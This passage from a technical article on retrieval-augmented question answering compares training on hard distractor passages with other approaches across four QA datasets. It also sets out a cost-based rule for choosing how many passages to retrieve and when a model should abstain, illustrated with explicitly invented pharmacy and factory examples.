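| Dataset | No relevant passage: untrained | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard distractors | Relevant passage present: untrained | Trained on reranked results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
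| PopQA | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQA | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Training on hard distractors helped most when the prompt held no relevant passage. Accuracy was then 3.6 to 11.0 points higher than with the best alternative for this model, and 5.3 to 16.1 points higher for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. When a relevant passage was present, the larger model scored up to 3.9 points lower than after training on reranked results, but still higher than with no training. The smaller model lost 1.5 points on Natural Questions and gained on the other three datasets.

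The prompt behind these figures asked for "a single concise answer" and did not offer the option to abstain. When no passage was relevant, a correct answer could only come from the model's parametric knowledge, which training had taught it to rely on in such cases. That is useful in a general assistant, but in a system that must answer from its documents, every such answer is a grounding violation. On Natural Questions, the trained model still failed to answer correctly in 68% of these cases, and most of those replies were presumably wrong answers rather than abstentions.

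The gain also depends on how distracting the passages are. On Natural Questions with ordinary reranked results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.8% after training on hard distractors, 50.7% with no training and 55.9% after training on reranked results. The lead of the model trained on hard distractors came from the third of the test with the most distracting passages, where it scored 47.6% against 39.1%. A team whose search returns mostly mild distractors might do better to train on its own search results.

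The more recent *RAGShaper* (2026) trains an agent to run several searches, using artificial tasks with planted distractors. When the researchers left the distractors out of the training, the average exact-match score fell from 48.8% to 33.8%. However, the comparison removed two parts of the method at once, and exact match does not separate wrong answers from refusals. That distinction matters because wrong answers increased when Joren and colleagues earlier tried to train a model to abstain.

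### Choosing *k* and a threshold

Most of these remedies exchange some correct answers for fewer wrong ones, so the best setting depends on what each outcome is worth. Adding a cost *s* for an abstention extends the scoring rule of do Rosario and colleagues to uses where silence also does harm. If a wrong answer costs *c*, answering is worthwhile when the probability *p* of being right meets this condition:

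*p* > (*c* − *s*) / (1 + *c*)

In one invented example, a hospital pharmacy uses an assistant to look up maximum doses. A wrong dose could hurt a patient, while a pharmacist who gets no answer can check the reference book, so *c* = 4 and *s* = 0, which gives the 80% break-even point described earlier. In another, a factory uses an assistant to suggest causes of machine faults. Technicians can test each suggestion within minutes, but without one the machine stands idle, so *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, and an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being correct is above 25%.

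The table compares four settings, again with invented figures. The rows without a threshold describe the system from the error budget. The strict threshold removes more than half of the passages and leaves some prompts with none, which makes it easy for the model to abstain.

| *k* | Threshold | Hit rate | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Pharmacy score | Factory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
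| 3 | None | 80% | 70.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 22.0 | 49.0 |
| 3 | Strict | 68% | 61.0% | 32.0% | 7.0% | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| 10 | None | 90% | 75.0% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 11.8 | 54.6 |
| 10 | Strict | 72% | 63.0% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 27.0 | 40.0 |

The pharmacy should use three passages and the strict threshold, even though this setting has the lowest hit rate and produces the fewest correct answers. The factory should use ten passages and no threshold. A team that chose by hit rate or accuracy would pick the factory's setting for both, although it is the worst of the four for the pharmacy.

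The same comparison works for real systems. If not answering scores zero, the rates that do Rosario and colleagues measured put the Gemini system ahead of OpenAI's as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the credit for a correct one. With a larger penalty, OpenAI's system does better.

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports a full sweep of thresholds for SABER, a method that decides whether a model should answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the error rate among the answers fell from 27.1% to 21.0%. Correct answers fell from 61.2% to 58.7% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 22.8% to 15.6%. The model would have answered about 26% of the newly declined questions correctly. That is almost exactly the factory's break-even point, so the factory's score would hardly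 change. The pharmacy's score would rise from −30.0 to −3.7, which is still worse than the zero that a system would score by never answering. The pharmacy would have to raise the threshold further or do without the system.

To fill in such a table, a team needs a test set that resembles real use, including questions that the documents can't answer in about the proportion that users ask them. A test with few of these will favour a large *k*. The set also has to be large enough, since with 500 questions a wrong-answer rate of 9% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, more than the gap between the two strict settings. The best-scoring of several settings will look better than it is by luck alone, so the team should choose a setting on one half of the questions and measure its result on the other.
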